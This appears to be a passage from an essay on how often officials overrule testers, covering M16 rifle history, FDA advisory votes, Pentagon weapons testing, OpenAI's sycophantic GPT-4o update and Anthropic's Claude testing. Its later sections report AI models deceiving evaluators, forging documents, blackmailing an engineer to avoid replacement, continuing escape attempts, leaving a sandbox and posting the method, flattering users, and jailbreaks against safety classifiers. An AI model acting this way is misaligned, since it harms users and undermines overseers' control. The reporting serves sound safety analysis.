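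The only formal evidence of bias the panel found was the Inspector General's inquiry into the 1962–63 rifle comparison, which did not concern powder. Several facts count against hostility to the M16 as the reason for the powder change. The Air Force, which strongly supported the M16, agreed in December 1963 to accept ball powder as an alternative for its own cartridges. Colt, which wanted the rifle to succeed, asked for the waivers. The Army was also having trouble with the same Du Pont powder in the M14's cartridge, and it bought ball powder for that rifle too.

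Deadlines explain the hurried choice in the spring of 1964 and the reluctance to stop deliveries once the war had expanded. In the year between, however, the Army was buying a limited number of M16s and had time to investigate Colt's warning. The more likely reason it did not is that few people thought the rifle had a future. The Army expected its dart-firing weapon to replace existing rifles, and in August 1964 the Secretary of the Army asked for a study to support making more M14s. The M16 went through about 250 tests, but only two were in a tropical climate.

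Divided responsibility made neglect easier. One command handled rifles and another ammunition, and the project manager could order a test and receive the results without anyone above him knowing. Even after reforms, the U.S. Army's *Review and Analysis of the Army Organizational Structure and Management Practices* (1968) called the number of bodies involved in developing and testing rifles "surprisingly large".

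Before the trouble with the powder, Stoner had Colt change the shape of the chamber, but nobody told Remington, which kept making cartridges that did not fit properly. The Air Force reported the resulting malfunctions in 1963, and the two companies agreed on the obvious remedy, which was to change the barrels back. Responsibility for the powder problem was harder to settle. Colt could blame the ammunition because its rifles had passed their acceptance tests, while Yount could blame the rifles because the Army had tested and approved the powder.

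## How often officials overrule their testers

The four rifle disputes cannot show how often the Army overruled its testers, because they are not typical of its decisions. The Caliber Board of 1928 is well known mainly because later armies adopted small, fast bullets, which seemed to prove the board right. When the Army followed advice, as when it adopted the M1 after two boards recommended it, there was no dispute to write about. Accounts of famous disputes can also be inaccurate, as the popular story about the AR-10 shows.

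### Remembered and forgotten decisions

Suppose testers make 1,000 recommendations and officials overrule 100 of them. Historians later write about 20 of those 100, because events seemed to vindicate the testers. They also write about 5 of the 900 recommendations that officials followed, because the results were disastrous. In these histories, officials overrule testers in 20 of 25 cases, or 80%, although the true rate is 10%.

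In this example, historians write about one in five overrulings but only one in 180 of the recommendations that officials followed, so an overruling is 36 times as likely to be written about. The true odds of an overruling are 1 to 9, but among the cases that readers see, the odds are 36 times as high, or 4 to 1.

To infer the rejection rate from the published cases, a reader would need to know that rejections were 36 times as likely to be written about. If officials had rejected 500 of the 1,000 recommendations, historians could still have written about the same number of cases, 20 rejections and 5 others. Estimating the rate requires a record of every recommendation, including the ones that led to nothing memorable.

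### Drug advisers and the FDA

US drug regulation has such a record. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. For some decisions, it convenes an advisory committee of mostly outside experts, which usually meets in public and votes. The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice.

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 advisory committee meetings on drugs and medical devices at which members voted between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice after 22% of the meetings. Departures were more common when the committee was divided, but media coverage and members' conflicts of interest made no detectable difference.

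Later studies of drugs alone found somewhat lower rates. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the FDA acted against 12% of 298 votes from 2010 to 2021. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the agency departed from the advice of 15% of 88 meetings, counting tied votes as departures. An older study that Daval and colleagues cite found a rate of 28% for new drugs between 1997 and 2006.

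Between 2008 and 2015, the FDA apparently rejected favourable and unfavourable advice from its advisory committees at nearly the same rate. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agency was stricter than its committees in 62 of 83 disagreements and more lenient in 21, but the committees also gave favourable advice far more often than unfavourable advice. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the FDA was stricter after 23% of favourable recommendations and more lenient in 19% of cases, apparently meaning 19% of unfavourable ones. Those percentages fit about 265 favourable and 110 unfavourable recommendations.

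Brennan's figures imply that in 73 of the 83 disagreements, the FDA declined to take a step its advisory committee wanted: approving a new product (48), approving a new use for an existing one (13), or acting on a safety concern, for instance by adding a warning (12). In the other ten, it took a step the committee had advised against.

Part of this pattern comes from the method. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA had done within a year, so a slow agency would seem to reject advice to act and accept advice to wait. The FDA later approved 29 of the 48 new products it had held back.

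Daval and colleagues measured agreement on new drugs at two points, and the difference is large:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA in agreement after one year | FDA in agreement by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After one year, the FDA had treated positive and negative votes alike. Given more time, it approved nearly every drug that a committee had supported and a third of those that a committee had opposed. The median wait for approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. The later count has smaller totals because it leaves out the first votes on eight drugs that went back to a committee.

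Many of the late approvals were probably not overrulings, because new evidence can arrive in two years. When one committee voted to delay approval of a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab until a trial had finished, the FDA waited for the results and then approved it. The FDA approved selinexor, another cancer drug, without waiting for the trial to finish, although its advisers had voted 8 to 5 for delay. But MedCity News reports that the agency had seen confidential early data from that trial, so it knew more than the committee did.

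A shorter deadline would miss decisions to overrule that came late. Under a one-year rule, the Caliber Board's 1928 recommendation of the .276 would count as followed, because MacArthur did not reject it until 1932.

The rate also depends on whether one divides by approvals or by negative votes. Of the 162 drugs in the table that the FDA had approved by late 2022, 20 (12%) had received a negative vote. Those 20 were 33% of the 60 drugs with a negative vote. Someone who knew only which drugs had reached the market and how the advisers had voted on them could calculate the 12% but not the 33%.

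The FDA record also supports the argument about memory. Brennan notes that lenient decisions usually get the most attention, although they are less common. The best-known recent case is the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which the FDA approved in 2021 after a nearly unanimous vote against it. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, lists nine other new drugs approved since 2011 after negative votes. They include roflumilast and florbetapir, which few people outside medicine could name.

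High agreement does not prove that the advisers had much influence. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may predict what the FDA was going to do anyway, or that the agency may arrange meetings to favour the answer it wants. The agency has some room to do this, since Chaudhry and colleagues found that half the voting members were temporary appointees brought in for particular meetings. The FDA's decisions matched the temporary members' majority in 87.5% of meetings and the permanent members' majority in 80.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

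The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, and the decline later steepened sharply. Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, counted 14 committee meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 the year before. A senior official told reporters that the committees were costly and slow. Sydnexis prepared for a meeting on its eye treatment at the agency's request, but the FDA cancelled the meeting and then rejected the treatment, which does not count as an overruling because no committee had voted.

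The FDA may also be going against its advisory committees more often in the votes it still holds. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that, by the investment bank Jefferies' count, the FDA went against three of seven votes that year, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. Two of the three were approvals after negative votes. If the true rate were still 16%, three or more of seven decisions would go against the vote about 9% of the time by chance, so the count is at most weak evidence of a rise. Meetings resumed in 2026 after a nine-month gap, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*.

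### What the Pentagon's test office can stop

Weapons testing is closer to the rifle cases, but its records are harder to count. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to judge new weapons independently of the services that buy them. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an article from the watchdog group POGO, cites the M16's malfunctions in combat as one of the reasons. In an operational test, troops use the weapon under realistic conditions.

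The Director can delay a purchase but cannot forbid it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapons programme may not go beyond a low initial rate of production until its operational testing is complete. The Director then reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon proved effective and suitable for combat. The final decision on larger production must wait until the Secretary of Defense and the defence committees in Congress have received the report, but the report does not need to be favourable. The Pentagon may also send a weapon into use before that decision, in which case the Director must report on it then.

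A count of weapons bought after an unfavourable report is hard to find, and the available figures measure only related things. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* reports that about two-thirds of the programmes tested in fiscal 2014 had a problem serious enough to hurt the Director's assessment. The Pentagon cancels a far smaller share of its programmes, so it must often buy weapons that did badly in some part of their tests. But a report of faults is usually a reason to fix a weapon, and officials who buy it after repairs have not overruled their testers.

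The reports do have consequences. DOT&E's fiscal 2011 report examined delayed programmes and concluded that test results caused delays far more often than the testing itself did. Thirty-seven of those programmes had slipped by more than three years, and the Pentagon eventually cancelled six.

The closest thing to a count of overrulings comes from an earlier stage, when officials decide whether a weapon is ready for operational testing. A different Pentagon office, responsible for tests during development, judged that four of seven programmes were not ready. *Premature Weapons Testing Drains Military Budget* (2014) reports that all four went ahead anyway, and that all but one of the programmes then showed significant problems. Four cases are too few for a rate, but they contrast sharply with the FDA. The programme managers had schedules to keep, and going ahead did not commit anyone to buying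 the weapon, so the warning was easy to reject.

Open conflict with DOT&E seems much rarer. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office, found significant disputes in 42 of 454 programmes, or 9%. However, these disputes were about the testing, and a service that accepts a test plan may still reject the test's conclusions.

DOT&E, like the FDA's committees, now produces fewer independent findings. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense cut its staff by more than half, and POGO reports that the office then planned to cover operational testing for 152 programmes, down from 251.

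### The Army's 6.8 mm rifle

The Army's new rifle was one of the programmes that left the office's list. In 2022 the Army chose Sig Sauer's rifle and light machine gun, now called the M7 and the M250. Both fire a 6.8 mm cartridge, close in calibre to the one MacArthur refused. Both also carry an electronic sight that measures the distance to the target and calculates where to aim.

DOT&E staff watched the Army's operational demonstration in October 2023 and issued a classified report in May 2024. According to the summary in DOT&E's *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)*, the new ammunition was more lethal than the existing rifle's against the targets tested. But a rifle fitted with the sight had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure, and soldiers rated the sight's usability as below average or failing. The office told the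 Army to keep working on reliability, the guns' fumes, and the muzzle suppressor, which became hot enough to burn people.

The Army had approved an urgent release of the weapons and begun issuing them in March 2024, before the report existed. It therefore cannot have overruled the report, although its leaders could have known how the demonstration five months earlier had gone. The office asked for improvements rather than a halt, and the Army's programme managers made several. Waiting for the report would have taken about two months, but waiting for a reliable rifle would probably have taken much longer.

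In the next trial, at Fort Campbell in October 2024, soldiers consistently passed their shooting qualification and could hit targets at long range. But DOT&E reported in June 2025 that reliability and safety still needed work. Soldiers said the fumes made them feel unwell, and the sight drifted out of alignment on most of the machine guns.

A month later the office ended its oversight of the weapons' operational testing. The rifle chapter of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives as the reason that the tests and reports needed for decisions on fielding and full production were complete. POGO calls the choice ironic because the office has its origins in the M16's failures. The official reason may be true, but the decision came two months after the staff cuts, and the office no longer had a duty to confirm through further operational tests that the Army had fixed the faults. It still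 oversees tests of the ammunition's lethality.

In October, Seck (2026) reported in *It's official* that a shorter, lighter version of the M7, the M8, would go to units at Fort Bragg from December 2026, less than three years after soldiers first received the M7, and seemed set to replace it. Soldiers had complained about the M7's weight and length and the wear caused by its high-pressure cartridges. Sig Sauer disputed some of the complaints at the time and now presents the M8 as proof of how quickly it responds to soldiers. The company has also shortened and lightened the M250 machine gun (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Sig Sauer's M250 Machine Gun Gets Shorter And Lighter After Army Feedback*), but the calibre of both weapons is unchanged.

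It is unclear how much credit the testers deserve for the M8. Weight and length were not among the main faults in DOT&E's public summaries, and a lighter rifle does not necessarily produce less gas or break down less often. A strict count of overrulings would leave this case out, but for more than two years the Army issued a rifle that its independent testers had found unreliable.

### A starting estimate for AI

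The drug studies suggest, as a first guess, that leaders reject between one in eight and one in five of their advisers' recommendations. If an AI developer's leaders had an independent 15% chance of rejecting each of ten recommendations, they would have about an 80% chance of rejecting at least one. A single known overruling is therefore weak evidence of whether a developer generally listens to its testers.

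The FDA treated positive and negative votes equally in the first year, which gives no reason to assume that officials in general dislike bad news more than good. The amount of disruption the advice would cause seems to matter more. When the FDA departed from the advice, it most often left things as they were, which for a new drug meant keeping it off the market. At a developer that already plans to release a model, the same inertia would favour releasing it.

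The FDA's safety votes, which concern medicines already on sale, may be a better guide to how developers will treat warnings about models already in use. After 12 of 27 meetings with such votes, the agency had not taken the recommended step within a year. Daval and colleagues, who allowed more time and studied a slightly later period, found that it had followed 23 of 26 safety votes. In many cases the agency may have been slow to act rather than unwilling, but a year's delay is far more serious for an AI model because its successor may be out by then.

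The FDA also does not make the drugs it judges. It earns nothing from a launch and takes much of the blame if a medicine proves dangerous. At an AI developer, the person who can reject a warning runs the company that wants to sell the model, a position closer to that of the Pentagon's programme managers. It seems reasonable to expect developers to reject warnings that threaten a launch date at well above the FDA's rate, though four weapons programmes are too few to show how far above.

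Keeping advice private could raise or lower the recorded rate of overruling. The FDA's advisers usually vote in public before it decides, so everybody can see when it overrules them, and approving aducanumab against their advice damaged its reputation. A company's leaders risk less when they reject private advice, which should make overrulings more common. But leaders can also talk private advisers into a milder recommendation before anyone writes it down, and the records would then show agreement. The law gives the Pentagon's testers some protection against this by requiring that their report reach Congress before full production begins. AI developers' legal duties are newer, and most of the advice their leaders act on stays inside the company.

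## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI developers seldom disclose advice they rejected, but OpenAI did in May 2025. It admitted that the week before, it had released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, even though some of its expert testers thought something was wrong with the update. The new version flattered users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started.

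Most of the evidence comes from two OpenAI statements, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from the end of April, and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, from 2 May 2025. OpenAI was explaining an embarrassing failure, so its admissions are easier to trust than its excuses. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a fuller account of the disagreement.

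### How users' feedback can train flattery

A sycophantic chatbot tells people what they want to hear, even when that is false or bad for them. According to OpenAI, the April version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential.

Training can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the model is adjusted to make highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

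Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and that fully solving it would take substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

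### The checks before release

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. In spot checks that staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers also talked to the new model at length and judged whether it behaved as it should.

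| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B tests | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Positive |
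| Spot checks | Expert testers' impressions | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |

The version that stood out in the A/B tests was known inside the company as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI had no evaluation of sycophancy in its release process. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company did not yet use their work to decide on releases. The thresholds in its safety framework did not cover sycophancy either. A test was possible, because Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

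### What the testers reported

According to OpenAI, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, but some said the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style.

Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about a more specific warning. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

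Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. OpenAI concedes that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But the company had a reason to describe the warning as vague, and employees speaking months later had a reason to remember it as clear. If the employees are right, the testers correctly identified the fault, and the decision to release is harder to excuse.

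Neither account mentions the testers asking OpenAI to hold the update back, so it is unclear whether the company overruled a recommendation, in the strict sense, or only discounted a warning. But OpenAI says it considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts and decided to release it anyway. This case is therefore closer to overruling than the M16's change of powder, where the testers never took the relevant measurement.

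OpenAI has not named the person who made the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. The company said it made the decision because the users who tried the new version liked it. It may also have had a commercial motive, since the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success by then.

### The case for releasing it

In this case, OpenAI relied on quantitative results rather than its vibe checks, and it had respectable reasons to do so. The programmer Simon Willison nevertheless took the company's description of those checks as more evidence that the entire AI industry runs on "vibes".

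An expert's feeling about tone is partly taste, and a small team can easily mistake its own taste for the public's. The Army's higher commands had rightly discounted such personal impressions in the rifle comparison of 1962–63. OpenAI could also expect to reverse a software update quickly if it went wrong.

OpenAI may not have known how reliable a vague warning from its testers was. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious personality fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10 and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of the 35 updates they doubt, or 23%, are then faulty, so a company that released every doubted update would be right more than three times out of four. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, too few to work out the real figures, and it has not published how often its testers were uneasy about versions that turned out well.

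### The case against releasing it

A 23% chance of a serious fault could still justify waiting. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and a delay would have done little harm compared with exposing them to such a fault. OpenAI had other high-scoring candidates, although they may have had the same fault if engineers had trained them on the same feedback.

The good results were also weak evidence that the testers were wrong. The offline evaluations had not tested for sycophancy, so good scores on them did not make sycophancy less likely. The A/B tests had a worse problem because they measured users' approval, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. That training had helped cause the sycophancy, and a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on such a test.

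The A/B tests also measured people's immediate reactions. OpenAI later admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy a compliment at first but later find repeated praise worthless, or make a bad decision because of it.

That left the expert testers as the only check likely to notice the problem. OpenAI says vibe checks are meant to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests miss, so disagreement with those tests was a poor reason to discount the vibe checks. Rifle range scores could mislead in a similar way, because they measured how well soldiers hit distant targets but not how often soldiers had such targets in battle.

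OpenAI seems to have trusted what it already measured, perhaps without any bias against its testers. Their feeling that something was off was harder to weigh than a percentage that could be compared with last month's. Before deciding, the company could have tried to test that feeling with a measurement, for example by giving HH and the previous version a few hundred bad business plans and counting how often each praised them.

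### A quick but partial reversal

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

By comparison, the first M16s with the new buffer left the factory more than two and a half years after Colt's warning about the powder. OpenAI still had the old version of its model and could restore it for everyone from its own computers. It also got clear, immediate feedback, because the flattery was obvious enough for people to mock it in public.

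But the earlier version was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a late-March update known as GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

The less conspicuous fault may have done more harm. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases do not prove that the chatbot caused the crises. HH probably played no part in most of them because it was available for only a few days, but GG and its successors were in use for months.

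### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to spot checks, explain each update's known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version first.

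OpenAI kept the promise about evaluations, at least for its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of prompts, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying ones.

But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader produced the published results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what that grader scored as flattery. Tests by outsiders give some reassurance. A Stanford team working with the charity Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

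In October 2025 OpenAI published more tests of how ChatGPT handles emotional reliance and mental distress. The company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update reduced unsatisfactory answers by 65–80%.

OpenAI was still under commercial pressure. That month, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

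Later reports on ChatGPT's default model focus on mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) includes tests of emotional reliance but no separate sycophancy score. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy privately, but outsiders can no longer track how it changes from one default model to the next.

A worrying test result for an August 2026 update again conflicted with reassuring trials with users. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of the model's replies that complied with policy fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, so the share that broke it tripled. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) calls the decline statistically significant but adds that trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable answers. The company released the update and promised to investigate the disagreement.

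OpenAI made real improvements on 2025. The trials looked for bad answers as well as approval, and OpenAI published the unfavourable result at launch. The new model also did better on the test than the previous May's version, which scored 85.2%. But trials with users can easily miss rare harms. If one conversation in 100,000 went badly and an update doubled that rate, a trial of 100,000 conversations would contain about two bad ones instead of one, a difference that chance could easily produce. OpenAI did not report how large its trials were.

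It is harder to check whether the company now listens to qualitative warnings, because an update it holds back may leave no public record. The best-documented later objection came from outside advisers and concerned a planned feature. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a council that the company set up in October 2025 to advise it on users' wellbeing. The same month, Altman announced an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations.

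When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that it could create unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and in March shelved it indefinitely.

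The advisers may deserve only part of the credit. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that staff and investors also objected, and that the company's age-detection system was making errors. OpenAI was also trying to drop peripheral projects, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Because the project was peripheral and investors opposed it, dropping it is a weak test of whether OpenAI would hold back an update that users liked.

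## Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has changed its plans several times because of unfavourable findings about its Claude models. In 2025 it retrained Claude Opus 4 after outside testers advised against using an early version. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at breaking into computers. But it released Opus 4 without having the same testers' results for the finished version, and nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview it began selling a comparable model to the public, with extra safeguards.

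### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research tests whether AI models deceive or sabotage the people they work for. Anthropic hired Apollo to examine an early snapshot of Opus 4, a copy taken partway through training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reproduces Apollo's summary. The snapshot deceived people strategically more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception under questioning. It forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Apollo still advised against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

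Anthropic's staff had seen similar behaviour and attributed it largely, though not entirely, to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none of the tests used an ordinary prompt, so an over-obedient model was bound to do badly. Anthropic had also accidentally left a relevant dataset out of the training. It restored the data, ran several more rounds of training, and concluded that it had largely fixed the obedience problem.

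Anthropic did not overrule Apollo on public release, because it never sold the version Apollo had warned about. Whether its staff kept using that version is unknown. The weak point is that Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. It relied instead on its own automated audit of similar scenarios, and concluded that Opus 4 now behaved roughly like other models already in use.

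That judgement may well have been right, but a developer that checks a repair only with its own tests can miss faults those tests don't detect. Running Apollo's tests again would have been the obvious check. The US Army did better with the AR-10, which it tested again in 1960 after the manufacturer replaced the barrel.

The finished Opus 4 also still behaved badly in some tests. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learned from a fictional company's emails that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. It threatened to expose him in 84% of trials, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Earlier models did this less often. The scenario left the model only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement, so the figure is little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

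Opus 4 also usually continued an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed it had already begun one. Anthropic started training against this behaviour very late, and it was still largely present at release. The company accepted this because the model rarely started such attempts and Anthropic trusted its own security to stop them.

In October 2025, five months after the launch, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the models Anthropic had deployed that summer at very low but not fully negligible. METR, an independent testing organisation, reviewed Anthropic's argument but did not repeat Apollo's tests.

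Outsiders know about Apollo's advice only because Anthropic published it. Fortune pointed out at the time that Google and OpenAI had drawn criticism for late or missing model cards. Other developers may have received similar advice without publishing it.

### Safeguards against a danger not ruled out

Opus 4 also did better than earlier Claude models on tasks related to biological weapons. At the time, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. At ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand sophisticated attackers without a state's backing. The main addition at ASL-3 was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones as they happen. Anthropic exempts some users from the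 classifiers.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need it. Anthropic explained that its policy required the stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it.

Under this rule, an unclear result had the same consequence as a bad one, which left less room for a generous interpretation. One internal team wrote up the evaluations and another criticised the report before Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. They ruled out any need for ASL-4 and kept the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

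Anthropic had also made the decision easier. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on the safeguards while its best model still did not need them. If it had waited for a worrying result, it would have had to choose between delaying the launch and weakening the rule.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was a much bigger advance. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking an early version's alignment before letting staff use it widely, a step it had never taken before. The model passed and went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Early versions still behaved recklessly on rare occasions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sealed computer and message the researcher. It did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

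Anthropic based its decision about releasing Claude Mythos Preview on the model's hacking results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and write programs to exploit them. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably, though on a test version that lacked some of the browser's defences.

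Outside testers found that Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network, a task they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. No other frontier model had done this. However, the network had no active defences, and the model failed to take over a second network that simulated industrial equipment. It also failed to find a new way to escape a properly configured sandbox.

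On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

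The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos Preview the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public altogether. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 as a general precaution, without knowing what the model might do, whereas Anthropic had specific evidence of what Mythos Preview could do.

Anthropic acted on a test finding, but it has not said whether its testers recommended withholding the model, so we can't say it followed their advice. It also had commercial reasons to limit the release. The model was expensive, at $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens, and selling it widely would have taken a lot of computing power. A limited release was also good publicity. But these motives would not explain why Anthropic restricted its partners to cybersecurity work, and the danger alone was enough to justify the decision.

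### How long the limit lasted

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. It gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

When a classifier detects a request to Fable 5 about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It admitted that the classifiers blocked many harmless requests, and said it had chosen broad safeguards rather than delay the release.

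Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic went from a model that no existing safeguards could make safe to a public version in under three months. Either the safeguards improved quickly or Anthropic lowered its standards. The evidence mostly supports the first explanation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch. Outsiders seeking rewards searched for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

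The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test, and Anthropic launched the model anyway. The company argued that perfect resistance is probably impossible, but that it could detect and stop attackers if jailbreaks were slow and expensive enough. It is unknown whether the institute advised waiting.

Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. This was a smaller finding, but the US government took a stricter view of it, and three days after the launch it barred foreign nationals from using both new models. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it shut the models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people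 could use. It later reported that weaker models could reproduce the results. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

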